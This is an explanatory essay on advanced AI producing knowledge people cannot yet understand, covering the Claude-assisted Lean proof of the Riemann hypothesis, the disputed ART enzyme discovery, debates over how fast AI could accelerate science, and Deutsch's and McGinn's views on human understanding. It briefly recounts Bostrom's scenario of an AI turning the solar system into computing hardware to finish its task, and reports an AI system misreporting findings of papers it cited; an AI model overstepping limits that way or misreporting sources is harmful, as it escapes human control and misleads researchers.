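# Advanced AI as a source of knowledge beyond human reach, and how that knowledge could be shared

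## What counts as knowledge beyond human reach

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of computer code. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after running it through several programs that check such code step by step. No person, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole proof. He conceded that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", according to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*.

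People use the phrase "knowledge beyond human reach" to mean several things. Some mean a discovery that a machine makes first and that specialists can then learn in the ordinary way. Others mean a result like Alpöge's, which everybody can rely on but nobody can explain, or truths that no human mind could grasp. In each case, "human reach" means what people can know collectively, so a theorem that only ten people understand is still within it. It has been a long time since any one person had a command of all of science. *Beweisprüfer und KI*, in the German magazine Spektrum, describes mathematicians who can hardly follow the abstracts of papers from another branch of mathematics, and research areas with fewer than a dozen people in them.

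### Knowing that a result holds and understanding why

Here, understanding a result means being able to explain why it holds, apply it to new cases and challenge it. Understanding comes in degrees. A person can know Pythagoras' theorem just by remembering from school that the square on the longest side of a right-angled triangle equals the sum of the squares on the other two. Someone who also understands the theorem can say why it holds, can work out what changes when the angle is not quite a right angle, and will object when somebody applies it to a large triangle drawn on a globe.

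*A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a related test from the philosophy of science. A theory is intelligible if scientists can recognise the kind of consequences it has without doing exact calculations. Newton's second law passes easily, because anyone who understands that force equals mass times acceleration can see that the same push accelerates a loaded cart less than an empty one. A table of measurements from a million carts would also give the right answer, to several decimal places, but it would fail the test.

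Mathematicians used to have little need of the distinction. The only way to check a proof was to follow its reasoning, so, as the Hindustan Times points out, convincing people that a theorem was true also meant explaining why. Lean, the programming language and checker that Alpöge used, separates the two by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones, whether or not any reader can see where the steps lead. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, had already turned to computer checking in 2020 because, Spektrum reports, nobody else knew his field well enough to vouch for one of his proofs. Half a year later, the proof was confirmed to be correct. Scholze understood his own argument but had no second person to confirm it, whereas in November 2026 confirmation came before an explanation, and the author was among those waiting for one.

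People often know things without understanding them. Most people who take a tablet for high blood pressure could not say how it works. They trust a doctor, who trusts a pharmacologist, and someone in that chain could explain at least part of it. With some machine discoveries, no one can give such an explanation, so people have to trust a test instead.

### Four grades

Knowledge that a machine has and people lack can be divided into four kinds, according to how hard it is for people to reach. The easiest to reach is *unfound but learnable*. No person has it yet, but experts could follow it if somebody explained it. The structure of DNA, which nobody knew in 1952 and schoolchildren now draw, was once knowledge of this kind. Some of this knowledge is already in print but scattered across different papers. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers connected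 Raynaud's syndrome, a painful narrowing of blood vessels in the fingers, with abnormally thick blood, that another set reported that fish oil thins the blood, and that the two sets rarely cited each other. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* emphasizes gaps like this one, because a language model can read an entire literature in minutes, while a specialist rarely has time to learn a second field.

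Claude supplied a more demanding example in August 2026. The Riemann hypothesis states that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. Brian Conrey showed in 1989 that more than two fifths of them do. Claude was asked to prove the whole hypothesis and failed, but according to Anthropic the attempt produced a new result, which Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied to understand it. Their preprint gives a proof that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the line. The references in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) list a new proof of the two-thirds theorem by Lamzouri in September and a preprint by Knausgård in October that raises the figure to 67.35%. The new proof and the improved figure are good evidence that people have learned the theorem, although in 2026 it is hard to rule out that machines did some of that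 work too.

A result is *checked but not understood* when a reliable test has shown that it is correct but no person can explain why. Alpöge's proof was checked but not understood when he released it. The four-colour theorem is an older and milder case. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to a long but finite list of configurations, which a computer then checked. People understand why the list is sufficient, but they cannot explain why every entry on it comes out right except by going through the list. Results can also move out of this grade. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which Holtz released on 2 December 2026, offers a short derivation meant for human readers, with one arithmetic bound still missing.

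Medicine has many examples of the *usable but unexplained*, meaning predictions, designs or treatments that work although people do not know why. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not work out how it acts until 1971. The AI system AlphaFold 2 is another example. It predicts the shapes of proteins with superhuman accuracy but, as Kaiser and colleagues note, cannot directly contribute a theory of how proteins fold. They add that such systems pick up statistical associations, so the route from input to output remains highly uncertain even when the answer is right. A record of good predictions covers only the cases people have tried and others like them, whereas a checked result such as a formal proof, written so that a computer can check every step, covers every case the theorem mentions.

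The last grade is knowledge *closed to human minds*, meaning knowledge that no person or group could understand however long they tried, if such knowledge exists. A family dog, for example, lives in a house with a mortgage but will never grasp what a mortgage is. People can be confident about this because they don't share the dog's limits and can see what it is missing. Nobody can see past human limits in the same way. A sufficiently advanced machine might, but if it reported that some truth was closed to people, they would have to take its word for it. Testing the claim would require a theory of all that human minds can achieve with teaching, new notation and centuries of shared effort, and no such theory exists.

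This is why nobody can point to a confirmed example. The other grades describe what people understand on a given date, but "closed" is a claim about every future date, and people may still come to understand something they have failed to understand so far. In chess, computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces by working backwards from checkmate. In one of these positions the winning side needs 549 moves, many of which look aimless even to strong players. The moves may follow a plan that no person could learn, or one that nobody has yet put into words. There may also be no plan, in which case there is nothing to understand and the computer has no insight that people lack. Length is a poor guide too. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again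 with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines.

### What it means for an AI system to know something

Philosophers usually require that a knower believe what it knows, and they disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs. For most purposes here, a weaker definition is enough, under which a system knows something if it can reliably produce the truth in question or act on it. The definition requires reliability to exclude lucky output. A program that printed every possible string of symbols would eventually print a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody would say it knew one, because it could not tell the proof from the other strings. Current models are far more reliable, but the Hindustan Times notes that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments before one passes Lean's check. In such cases it seems fairer to credit the knowledge to the model and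 the checker together.

Such knowledge may lie in a system's outputs. Anyone with the right training can read a proof, a formula or a theory, however the machine produced it. Kaiser and colleagues compare this with human science, where researchers don't submit measurements of their brain activity with their papers. They propose that AI should aim to produce outputs of this kind, specifically mathematical theories in which people can see and test the links between measurable quantities.

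Such knowledge may also lie in a system's internal parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. AlphaFold 2 outputs one structure at a time, and whatever general regularities it uses to get from a protein's amino acid sequence to its shape are in the parameters, not the outputs. This would not matter if people already knew the regularities. Kaiser and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, in which a program may compute factorials in a loop or by calling itself repeatedly. Its user need not care which, because the user knows what a factorial is. With a protein predictor, nobody can state the connection between sequence and shape, which is what a scientist wants to learn. Researchers try to recover it by changing inputs to see which affect the prediction, by fitting a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one, or by designing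 the system from the start under constraints that keep it readable.

Some knowledge shows only in what a system can do, as a cyclist's sense of balance shows only in riding. Noahpinion quotes an account of GPT-5, a model made by OpenAI, working with an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo. The model proposed experiments and used the results to choose the next ones, and the cost of producing a protein fell by 40%. Another laboratory could copy the resulting recipe from a page, but it would need access to the model itself to choose experiments with the same skill. Where the knowledge lies therefore also affects how people can share it. Text spreads by copying, parameters spread only if their owner publishes them or somebody steals them, and an ability spreads through use of the running system.

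### How the idea developed

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the idea its classic form in 1965. "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Since these activities include designing machines, it could design still better ones, and people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition leaves open whether people could understand what the machine told them.

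Real programs were far more modest. BACON, a discovery program of the 1970s and 1980s, searched data for simple numerical laws relating two variables. Jedlička (2026) points out in *Quo Vadis?* that human scientists had explicitly written all the rules in systems of that generation, so little about them was hard to understand.

Ted Chiang's very short story "Catching crumbs from the table", published in *Nature* in 2000, describes a world in which ordinary humans benefit from new science but understand only fragments of it. The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal, 25 years after anyone last submitted original research. The discoveries come from enhanced humans, called metahumans, rather than machines. Ordinary scientists try to interpret metahuman science by studying translations of papers, taking devices apart and observing research sites from a distance. The editorial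 defends this work as worthwhile, partly because its readers may find applications that the metahumans, who have little sense of ordinary human concerns, have overlooked.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described one possible design for a superintelligent system, an "oracle" that only answers questions. Kaiser and colleagues use the same word for a black box that makes accurate predictions from data. Bostrom argued that even an oracle people did not trust could be useful if they asked it for answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. The events of November 2026 came close to that arrangement, though Claude was a collaborator in the search and not a sealed-off oracle. The book also describes a grimmer scenario, mentioned in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in which an AI given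 the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on it.

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA. The term covers any AI system or collection of systems that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, so it does not require a single superior mind. He argued that PASTA could transform the world even if it were narrower than human-like general intelligence, and he put the chance of something close to it by 2036 at more than 10%. In 2026 Jedlička judged that in the most automated research the scientist's role can already shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it, though he also listed hallucination, opacity and limited robustness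 among the faults of current systems.

### What people disagree about

Writers disagree about how far discovery of this kind will go. Noahpinion expects it to overcome a slowdown in research, since the easy ideas have gone and new ones take ever more researchers to find. But the essay also says AI may never get much better than the best humans at judgement and intuition, and that its advantage may remain in speed, memory and breadth. If so, people should be able to learn much of what machines find, even if they had not found it themselves. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. The proof cannot settle this, because mathematics has a quick and nearly conclusive test of whether an answer is right, and most sciences do not.

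People also disagree about whether humans can follow what AI discovers, and how much it matters if they can't. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Martin Bridson, president of the institute that offers a prize for the problem, expects understanding to take time. That delay is tolerable if machines stop producing new results long enough for people to catch up. If they produce results faster than people can absorb them, the backlog could grow forever, even if people are capable of understanding every result in it.

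Another question is who should have the knowledge and the means of getting more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, compared the Riemann announcement to a private company reporting that it had produced a million tons of enriched uranium. He is alarmed by the capability that the theorem reveals. Alpöge's code was public from the first day, and dozens of people compiled it themselves, but the version of Claude he had used to find it was internal.

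## How far machine discovery could outrun people

Machines can make some discoveries using only a computer, while others require a laboratory or hospital patients. Much of the disagreement about how far AI could get ahead of people is about how many important discoveries require laboratory work, and how much time good thinking can save there.

### How a machine can find what nobody knows

The simplest way for machines to outrun people in discovery is to generate many candidates and test each one automatically. In 2000 the physicist Stephen Wolfram wanted to find the simplest set of axioms from which all of ordinary logic follows. The simplest set then known used nine operations. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram recalls that his computer searched the possibilities systematically and found a single axiom with six, which he says he could never have constructed himself.

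When candidate solutions are long, there are too many to list. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a language model to make better guesses. A person supplies a program that attempts some task and a second program that scores any attempt. The language model proposes changes to the first program, the scorer runs and rates each new version, and the best versions go back to the model as material for the next round. The model only has to suggest a good change occasionally, because the scorer throws out the rest. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 needed 49. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that this approach works so well in mathematics and programming because checking a candidate costs almost nothing. In biomedicine, every test is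 slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

In a game, a machine can also produce its own training material. A program that learns Go by self-play starts with random moves. The rules determine who won each game, and training makes the program more likely to choose the moves that led to wins. It then plays against its improved self, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. AlphaGo Zero learned this way without human games and overtook an earlier version that had learned from them. The method needs rules that a computer can apply exactly. Nobody has such rules for a living cell, so a program cannot learn biology this way.

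Machines can also find patterns in data with too many variables for people. Wolfram describes a cloud of points that looks random until somebody turns it to the right angle. With three variables, a person can find that angle by hand. Leash Biosciences, an American start-up, says it has tested 6.3 million molecules against almost 1,000 proteins and collected over 44 billion measurements, according to *ИИ-учёных будут обучать на 44 млрд результатов реальных экспериментов* (2026). Whether a molecule sticks to a protein may depend on hundreds of its features at once, and a learning program can try far more combinations than a chemist. But the pattern it finds may hold only for the data it has seen. Wolfram trained small neural networks on part of a smooth wave, like the motion of a weight on a spring. They reproduced that part well enough but failed to continue it.

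In 1986 Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome by combining papers that were already in print. Discoveries of this kind need no new data, and the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of fields. A thousand specialities make 499,500 pairs, and a scientist who has mastered two specialities covers one pair. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, says no human can read and integrate all the relevant papers. A language model comes much closer, but it produces a hypothesis that somebody still has to test. In a small controlled trial of Swanson's hypothesis in 1989, fish oil delayed the spasms in patients who had Raynaud's syndrome on its own, but not in those who had it because of another disease.

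Finally, a machine can run experiments. King led the work on Adam, a robot that studied the genes of yeast. Adam started with several competing hypotheses, chose the experiment that would best distinguish them, ran it and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Its successor, Eve, screened possible drugs and used the results of each batch to choose the next. Experiments supply information that isn't in any paper or database, and that a machine can't get by reasoning about what people have already written.

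### Whether a system trained on human writing can surpass it

A language model trained to predict human writing could surpass the people who wrote it, because that writing includes records of things the writers themselves could not predict. This answers the common objection that a model that learned perfectly would write only as well as the best people. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who painstakingly recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never worked out the laws of their motion.

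Suppose an AI system, trained only on texts from before 1602, has to predict the next position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Brahe had to look at the sky to know what to write, so imitating his ideas about the planets will not be enough. Mars sometimes appears to reverse direction, and the system will score better if it can work out when. Training strengthens whatever parts of the system make its predictions more accurate, so it would reward a better grasp of planetary motion than Brahe had, even though people wrote all the training text.

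This shows that training would reward the discovery, but training might still not produce it. Before Kepler, astronomers predicted the planets' positions fairly well for centuries by adding circles to circles, and a network might settle on something similar. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Astronomy is also a favourable case, because Kepler could find his laws from observations alone. *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Duraisamy, 2025) argues that training on more data only teaches a system which things go together, while science requires knowing what happens when somebody intervenes. That is too strong as a claim about all of science, but the problem is serious in medicine. People who take vitamins may live longer because the vitamins work or because healthier people buy them, and the best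 way to find out is a trial that assigns the vitamins at random.

Current AI systems learn from more than human writing. Developers also train them on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and the systems can use tools and read the results of new experiments. AlphaEvolve, for example, found its method for multiplying matrices by testing candidates rather than copying an existing one. AI systems are therefore not generally limited to what people have written down, though they may be in subjects where nobody has recorded the right data.

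### The case for a rapid acceleration

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known version of the fast view in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He imagined a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicted that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

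Amodei listed slow experiments, missing data and human institutions among the things that would hold the system back. But he argued that a small number of discoveries drive most of the progress in biology, many of them new ways to measure or alter cells, and that people make these discoveries later than they could. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted into a tool for editing genes. Biologists had noticed its odd repeating DNA in the 1980s, but the tool came about 25 years later. Some of that time went on necessary experiments, but much of it passed because few people were studying the system. A large population of expert AI systems could have studied it much sooner, and each new tool would make the next discovery easier.

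He made a similar argument about clinical trials. Many are slow because the drugs barely work, and it takes a lot of patients to tell a small benefit from chance. A drug with twice the effect needs roughly a quarter as many patients. If AI designed much better drugs, trials would get shorter without anyone lowering the standard of proof.

Holden Karnofsky argues that for most of history, more people meant more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. This growth loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. The PASTA systems that Karnofsky described could restore it, because their discoveries would earn money that could buy computers to run more copies. Raising and educating a scientist takes over twenty years, whereas a trained system can be copied as quickly as a file. King expects thousands of AI scientists to work together on single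 problems. He says that progress towards the goal of automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 is ahead of schedule.

### The case for a slower pace

Suppose that thinking takes up half the time in a research project and experiments take up the other half. If thinking became instantaneous, the project would go only twice as fast. Any further speedup would require fewer or faster experiments. Duraisamy notes that a single experiment to determine the structure of a protein can take months and cost thousands of dollars. Many copies of an AI system could run experiments in parallel if people built the laboratories, but testing whether a treatment still works after five years would still take five years.

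Robots cannot yet replace skilled lab workers. Yuval Elani, a biochemical technologist at Imperial College London, told CNN that biology needs a robot that can do the fiddly one-off tasks a good student does almost by instinct. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he thinks robotics is not close to that.

Wolfram makes a deeper argument, that some processes cannot be predicted faster than by running them. He calls this computational irreducibility. It is easiest to see in a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells with a rule for producing the next row. Each cell's new colour depends only on the old colours of the cell and its two neighbours. Under one rule, a cell becomes black if any of the three was black, so a first row with a single black cell grows into a solid triangle. We can predict this pattern without drawing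 every row, and we know that after a million steps there will be 2,000,001 black cells in a line.

Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left neighbour. Otherwise, it takes the opposite colour. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first five rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The triangle keeps growing, but its middle soon looks random. The obvious way to find the colour of the centre cell after a million steps is to compute all million steps, and Wolfram believes there is no real shortcut. Nobody has proved this, and in 2019 he offered a prize to anyone who could prove or disprove it.

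To see whether AI could find shortcuts of this kind, Wolfram trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. The network was given the top half of a pattern and had to continue it. It did well where the behaviour was simple but got the complicated parts only vaguely right. It had only about 800,000 parameters, far fewer than current models, so the experiment is weak evidence about what they can do. The theoretical argument is more important because it would apply to any computer, but it depends on an unproved principle that Wolfram proposed about the limits of computation.

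Even if the principle is right, discovery need not be slow. Wolfram himself says that irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that someone can predict with limited effort. For example, nobody can follow every molecule of air in a room, but a short formula gives the pressure. AlphaFold's predictions suggest that the final shape of a protein is often predictable in this way too. Irreducibility means that machines will never finish science, but nobody claims that they will finish it in ten years. Irreducibility would support the slow view only if it applied to the questions that matter most, such as what a new drug does to a whole body over several years. It may well apply to them, since simulating every atom in a living cell takes far longer than watching the cell.

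Amodei accepts that experiments set a limit, and Wolfram accepts that AI can find new shortcuts, so their views are closer than they first appear. They disagree about how many experiments a better thinker could avoid.

### Anthropic's enzyme claim

The most disputed evidence from biology concerns a pattern of DNA that looks somewhat like CRISPR. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (23 September 2026) announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that 949 Claude sessions worked for 21.5 hours without human intervention and covered 1.94 billion groups of proteins. Claude gathered over 200,000 genes and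 picked out 20 for a closer look.

One of the Claude agents noticed units of about 200 DNA letters repeating one after another in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They explain that ordinary search programs sort DNA by features that researchers specify in advance, so they miss oddities nobody thought to specify. Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA itself. Other scientists had published the genome of one of these viruses in 2021 and identified the enzyme but, according to Anthropic's study, not the repeats.

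Anthropic's human scientists then did the laboratory work. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that they reanalysed data from a 2022 infection experiment and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. The small RNAs appeared again when they put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria. They have not shown that the reverse transcriptase is active or that it uses these RNAs, and do not know what the system does. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, read a draft and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". The study had not been peer reviewed. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Amodei told the UN Security Council the finding was "preliminary" but might be a new way to edit genes.

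Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already found the same thing. He told elDiarioAR (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*) that the group had identified and characterised the sequences in 2022 and called them "jumbotrons", but had not published the work. He also rejected the comparison with CRISPR. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and Mestre says this included drafts of his thesis. He says his material may have reached the model through training, but he thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists knew more beforehand and guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. He says he has no proof that the company used his work.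 Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

Some evidence bears on the first explanation. Anthropic gave the same DNA to seven of its models. When the sequences were in the prompt, the four most capable models spotted the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the models had to open files and use analysis tools, one of the four spotted them in only 32%. This suggests that a good model can see the repeats without having read about them. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and the test does not show how the agents picked this gene out of 200,000. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes. The team used a model trained only on DNA, so it could not have learned about repeats from a thesis. An outside audit of Claude's training data and of the full instructions for the search would do more to settle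 the question.

Mestre's second explanation is harder to dismiss. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the study's six authors are senior molecular biologists and that the lead author had worked in the lab of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. He thinks AI is good at finding rare items in large amounts of data when experts direct it, but less good at imaginative breakthroughs.

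On present evidence, Claude helped to find in a day something that Anthropic says would take an expert weeks or months. If Mestre is right, at least one group of people already knew about it, so the discovery did not go beyond human knowledge. Even on Anthropic's account, ART was something people had not yet found but could understand, since biologists understood the pattern as soon as they saw it in Claude's report. No experiments yet support the claim that ART is a gene-editing tool.

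### Evidence from other laboratories and clinics

In a chemistry project from October 2026, Google and the start-up Molecule.one connected Google's model Gemini 4 Argon to Maria, Molecule.one's system for running an automated laboratory. According to IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, earlier robot laboratories had worked on goals that scientists set. In 2023, for example, a system at Berkeley made 36 of the 57 materials on its list. This time the AI also had to propose the goal, with a few hints from people. Within three days it suggested a way to join two common building blocks of drugs by removing one nitrogen atom, with all the steps in one container.

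Maria planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and human chemists adjusted the plan. The laboratory work and analysis took about six days, and the round largely failed. The chemists traced the failure to two starting materials that react badly with each other. Nearly all the experiments used both, and neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen the problem. One experiment without that pair had worked. After the AI replaced the problem ingredients, 37 of the next 96 attempts succeeded, as did six of the seven final tests. The whole project took a month. The results, released as a preprint, come from the companies' own tests and have not yet been independently confirmed.

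Both sides can cite this case. Taking a new reaction from first idea to working method in a month is very fast. But the AI's quick planning did not prevent a wasted round, and people learned a fact about two chemicals only when somebody mixed them. The system also misreported the findings of papers it cited. The researchers think more computing power would fix some of the system's faults.

Leash's tests suggest that the weakness extends beyond one project. The company built virtual laboratories from its own measurements, and AI agents ran about 100,000 series of experiments in them over six weeks. The agents chose unpromising experiments and did not always change their strategy when the data contradicted their predictions. Leash sells training for such agents, so it has an interest in finding faults, but it has published some of the virtual laboratories and thousands of records that others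 can check.

The evidence is stronger where a system only has to analyse existing data. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a test of the system OpenScientist on five biomedical problems, with experts judging the results. OpenScientist used proteins in the blood to build a model of how long people would survive, which made successful predictions for people whose data the researchers had held back. The system did in minutes what the researchers say takes people months. However, scientists had chosen the questions, and earlier studies had collected the data.

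Medicines are the hardest test, because a drug has to work in patients. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from AI-focused biotechnology companies advance from Phase II, the stage at which trials usually first test whether a drug works, compared with 29% across the industry. If the difference is real, about half as many drugs again get through. But the data are limited, and these companies may have picked easier diseases. A higher success rate also doesn't make any single trial shorter. Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, doubts that AI will cure most diseases within ten years. According to a headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*, the chief executive of Novartis expects AI to cut drug development from 12 years to 8 within a decade. That would be a major improvement, but far less than the tenfold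 compression that Amodei predicted.

### What would favour each view

So far, the evidence favours the fast view for searching and analysing existing data, and the slow view for most work that needs new experiments. ART could be an early test of whether that will change. CRISPR took about 25 years to go from a curious repeat to a gene-editing tool. If somebody works out what ART does and other laboratories have a useful tool based on it within two or three years, that would be good evidence that expert systems can remove the long delays Amodei described. If ART proves useless, that would show little, since most curious patterns in DNA never become tools.

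A better measure would be the number of experiments needed to reach a result that other laboratories can repeat. If the fast view is right, this number will fall sharply as models improve, because they will rule out bad ideas, such as mixing the incompatible chemicals, before anyone tries them. The slow view will look much stronger if models keep improving at mathematics and coding while their experiments fail as often as before, or if AI systems produce ever more hypotheses but the number of confirmed findings hardly rises.

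It will take longer to distinguish the two views by drug approvals, because even on the Novartis forecast, a drug discovered in 2026 would not reach patients until about 2034. Trial results will come sooner. If drugs designed with AI have much larger effects, their trials should need fewer patients and finish earlier, which should be visible before 2030.

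## Whether people could understand everything a machine discovers

If machines get far ahead, people could still catch up by learning what the machines have found, unless some of it is beyond human understanding. The physicist David Deutsch thinks people could understand all of it. The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky think that human minds, like those of other animals, have built-in limits that put some truths out of reach. It may also be that people could understand any discovery given enough time, but that some would take longer than anyone has.

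### Deutsch's argument that people can explain anything

Deutsch made his case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), partly in reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". For him, an explanation has to account for what people observe and be hard to vary. *Book Review*, an online summary of the book, illustrates this with the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold. Anyone could test that theory, but it explains nothing, because the amount could just as well have been two kilograms.

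The argument starts with an imaginary machine that Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes symbols on a paper tape. He proved that one such machine, given the right program, can compute anything that any other can, and he conjectured that nothing else could compute more. Deutsch told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, that he had since proved the conjecture, assuming that quantum theory is true.

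Deutsch then argues that a human brain is a universal computer too. Anyone who can follow simple instructions can work through a program by hand. The brain may run out of memory, but people have added to their memory for centuries with pencil and paper, and now do so with computers. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. If the work takes longer than a lifetime, the next generation can continue it. Instruments similarly extend the senses, so people can study radio waves even though nobody can see them.

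Deutsch claims that anything the laws of nature allow can be achieved with the right knowledge. If there were something the laws allowed but no knowledge could bring about, every attempt at it would fail, and that failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation, so there would have to be a law behind this one, and the laws would have forbidden the thing after all.

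Finally, Deutsch argues that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, like the ability to run any program. He thinks people have it, Neanderthals had it and no other surviving species does. A mind with this ability may be slow or forgetful, but no kind of explanation is beyond it. He concludes that AI scientists will never use a concept that people are inherently unable to understand.

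The weak point is the move from what knowledge can achieve to what people can understand. No dog will ever build a suspension bridge. That regularity has an explanation, but it concerns dogs and doesn't make bridges impossible. If people permanently failed to understand something, the explanation might likewise lie in the human brain, and a different kind of mind might succeed. Deutsch says that a realm only superhumans could explain would be no better than the supernatural. But he assumes that what no person can explain has no explanation, which is the point he and Rees disagree about.

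Deutsch could answer that people, unlike dogs, would notice the failure, investigate it and find a way around it. He may be right, but only if people are universal explainers, and he has no proof of that comparable to Turing's. He told Carroll that explanatory universality has no rigorous definition, because people can always invent new kinds of explanation.

### Running a program without understanding it

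A person with enough paper could run a superhuman AI's program by hand and still not understand what the AI understands, so the fact that people can run any program doesn't establish Deutsch's conclusion. The philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment in 1980 that shows why. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, he looks up which symbols to send back, and his answers are perfect, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle was arguing that computers don't understand what they process, but the example applies just as well to a person who works through an AI's program by hand.

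A contributor to the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* makes the same point about his younger self. In kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic, so in principle he could have performed any computation. But he would not have known why he was doing any of it, and he could not have worked out a step he had forgotten. Nor could he have explained the result, applied it to a new case or challenged it.

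A common reply to Searle is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book and paper. Even if that is right, the man himself doesn't have that understanding. Einstein's pencil was a different sort of aid, because he chose the steps he wrote down and took the important results back into his head, where he could reason further with them.

Deutsch doesn't rely on the shortcut. He told Carroll that the ability to run any program is a property of the brain's hardware, whereas the ability to explain things is a property of its software. The argument from computation is therefore incomplete. It gives good reason to think that a person could copy every step taken by any mind, however advanced, but the person might still not understand the purpose of those steps.

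### The case for built-in limits

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to an understanding of that theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the theory of electrons, but electrons are still real. McGinn insists that a truth closed to people would also be natural, so Deutsch's complaint about the supernatural does not apply to his view.

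McGinn imagines a mind in which every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. Such a mind could watch water boil and wonder why, but it could never understand the explanation because it could not form the idea of a molecule. McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. Looking inward shows them their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain, and examining a brain shows them only cells and signals. He concludes that some property of the brain links these cells and signals to experiences, and that people cannot form the concept of it.

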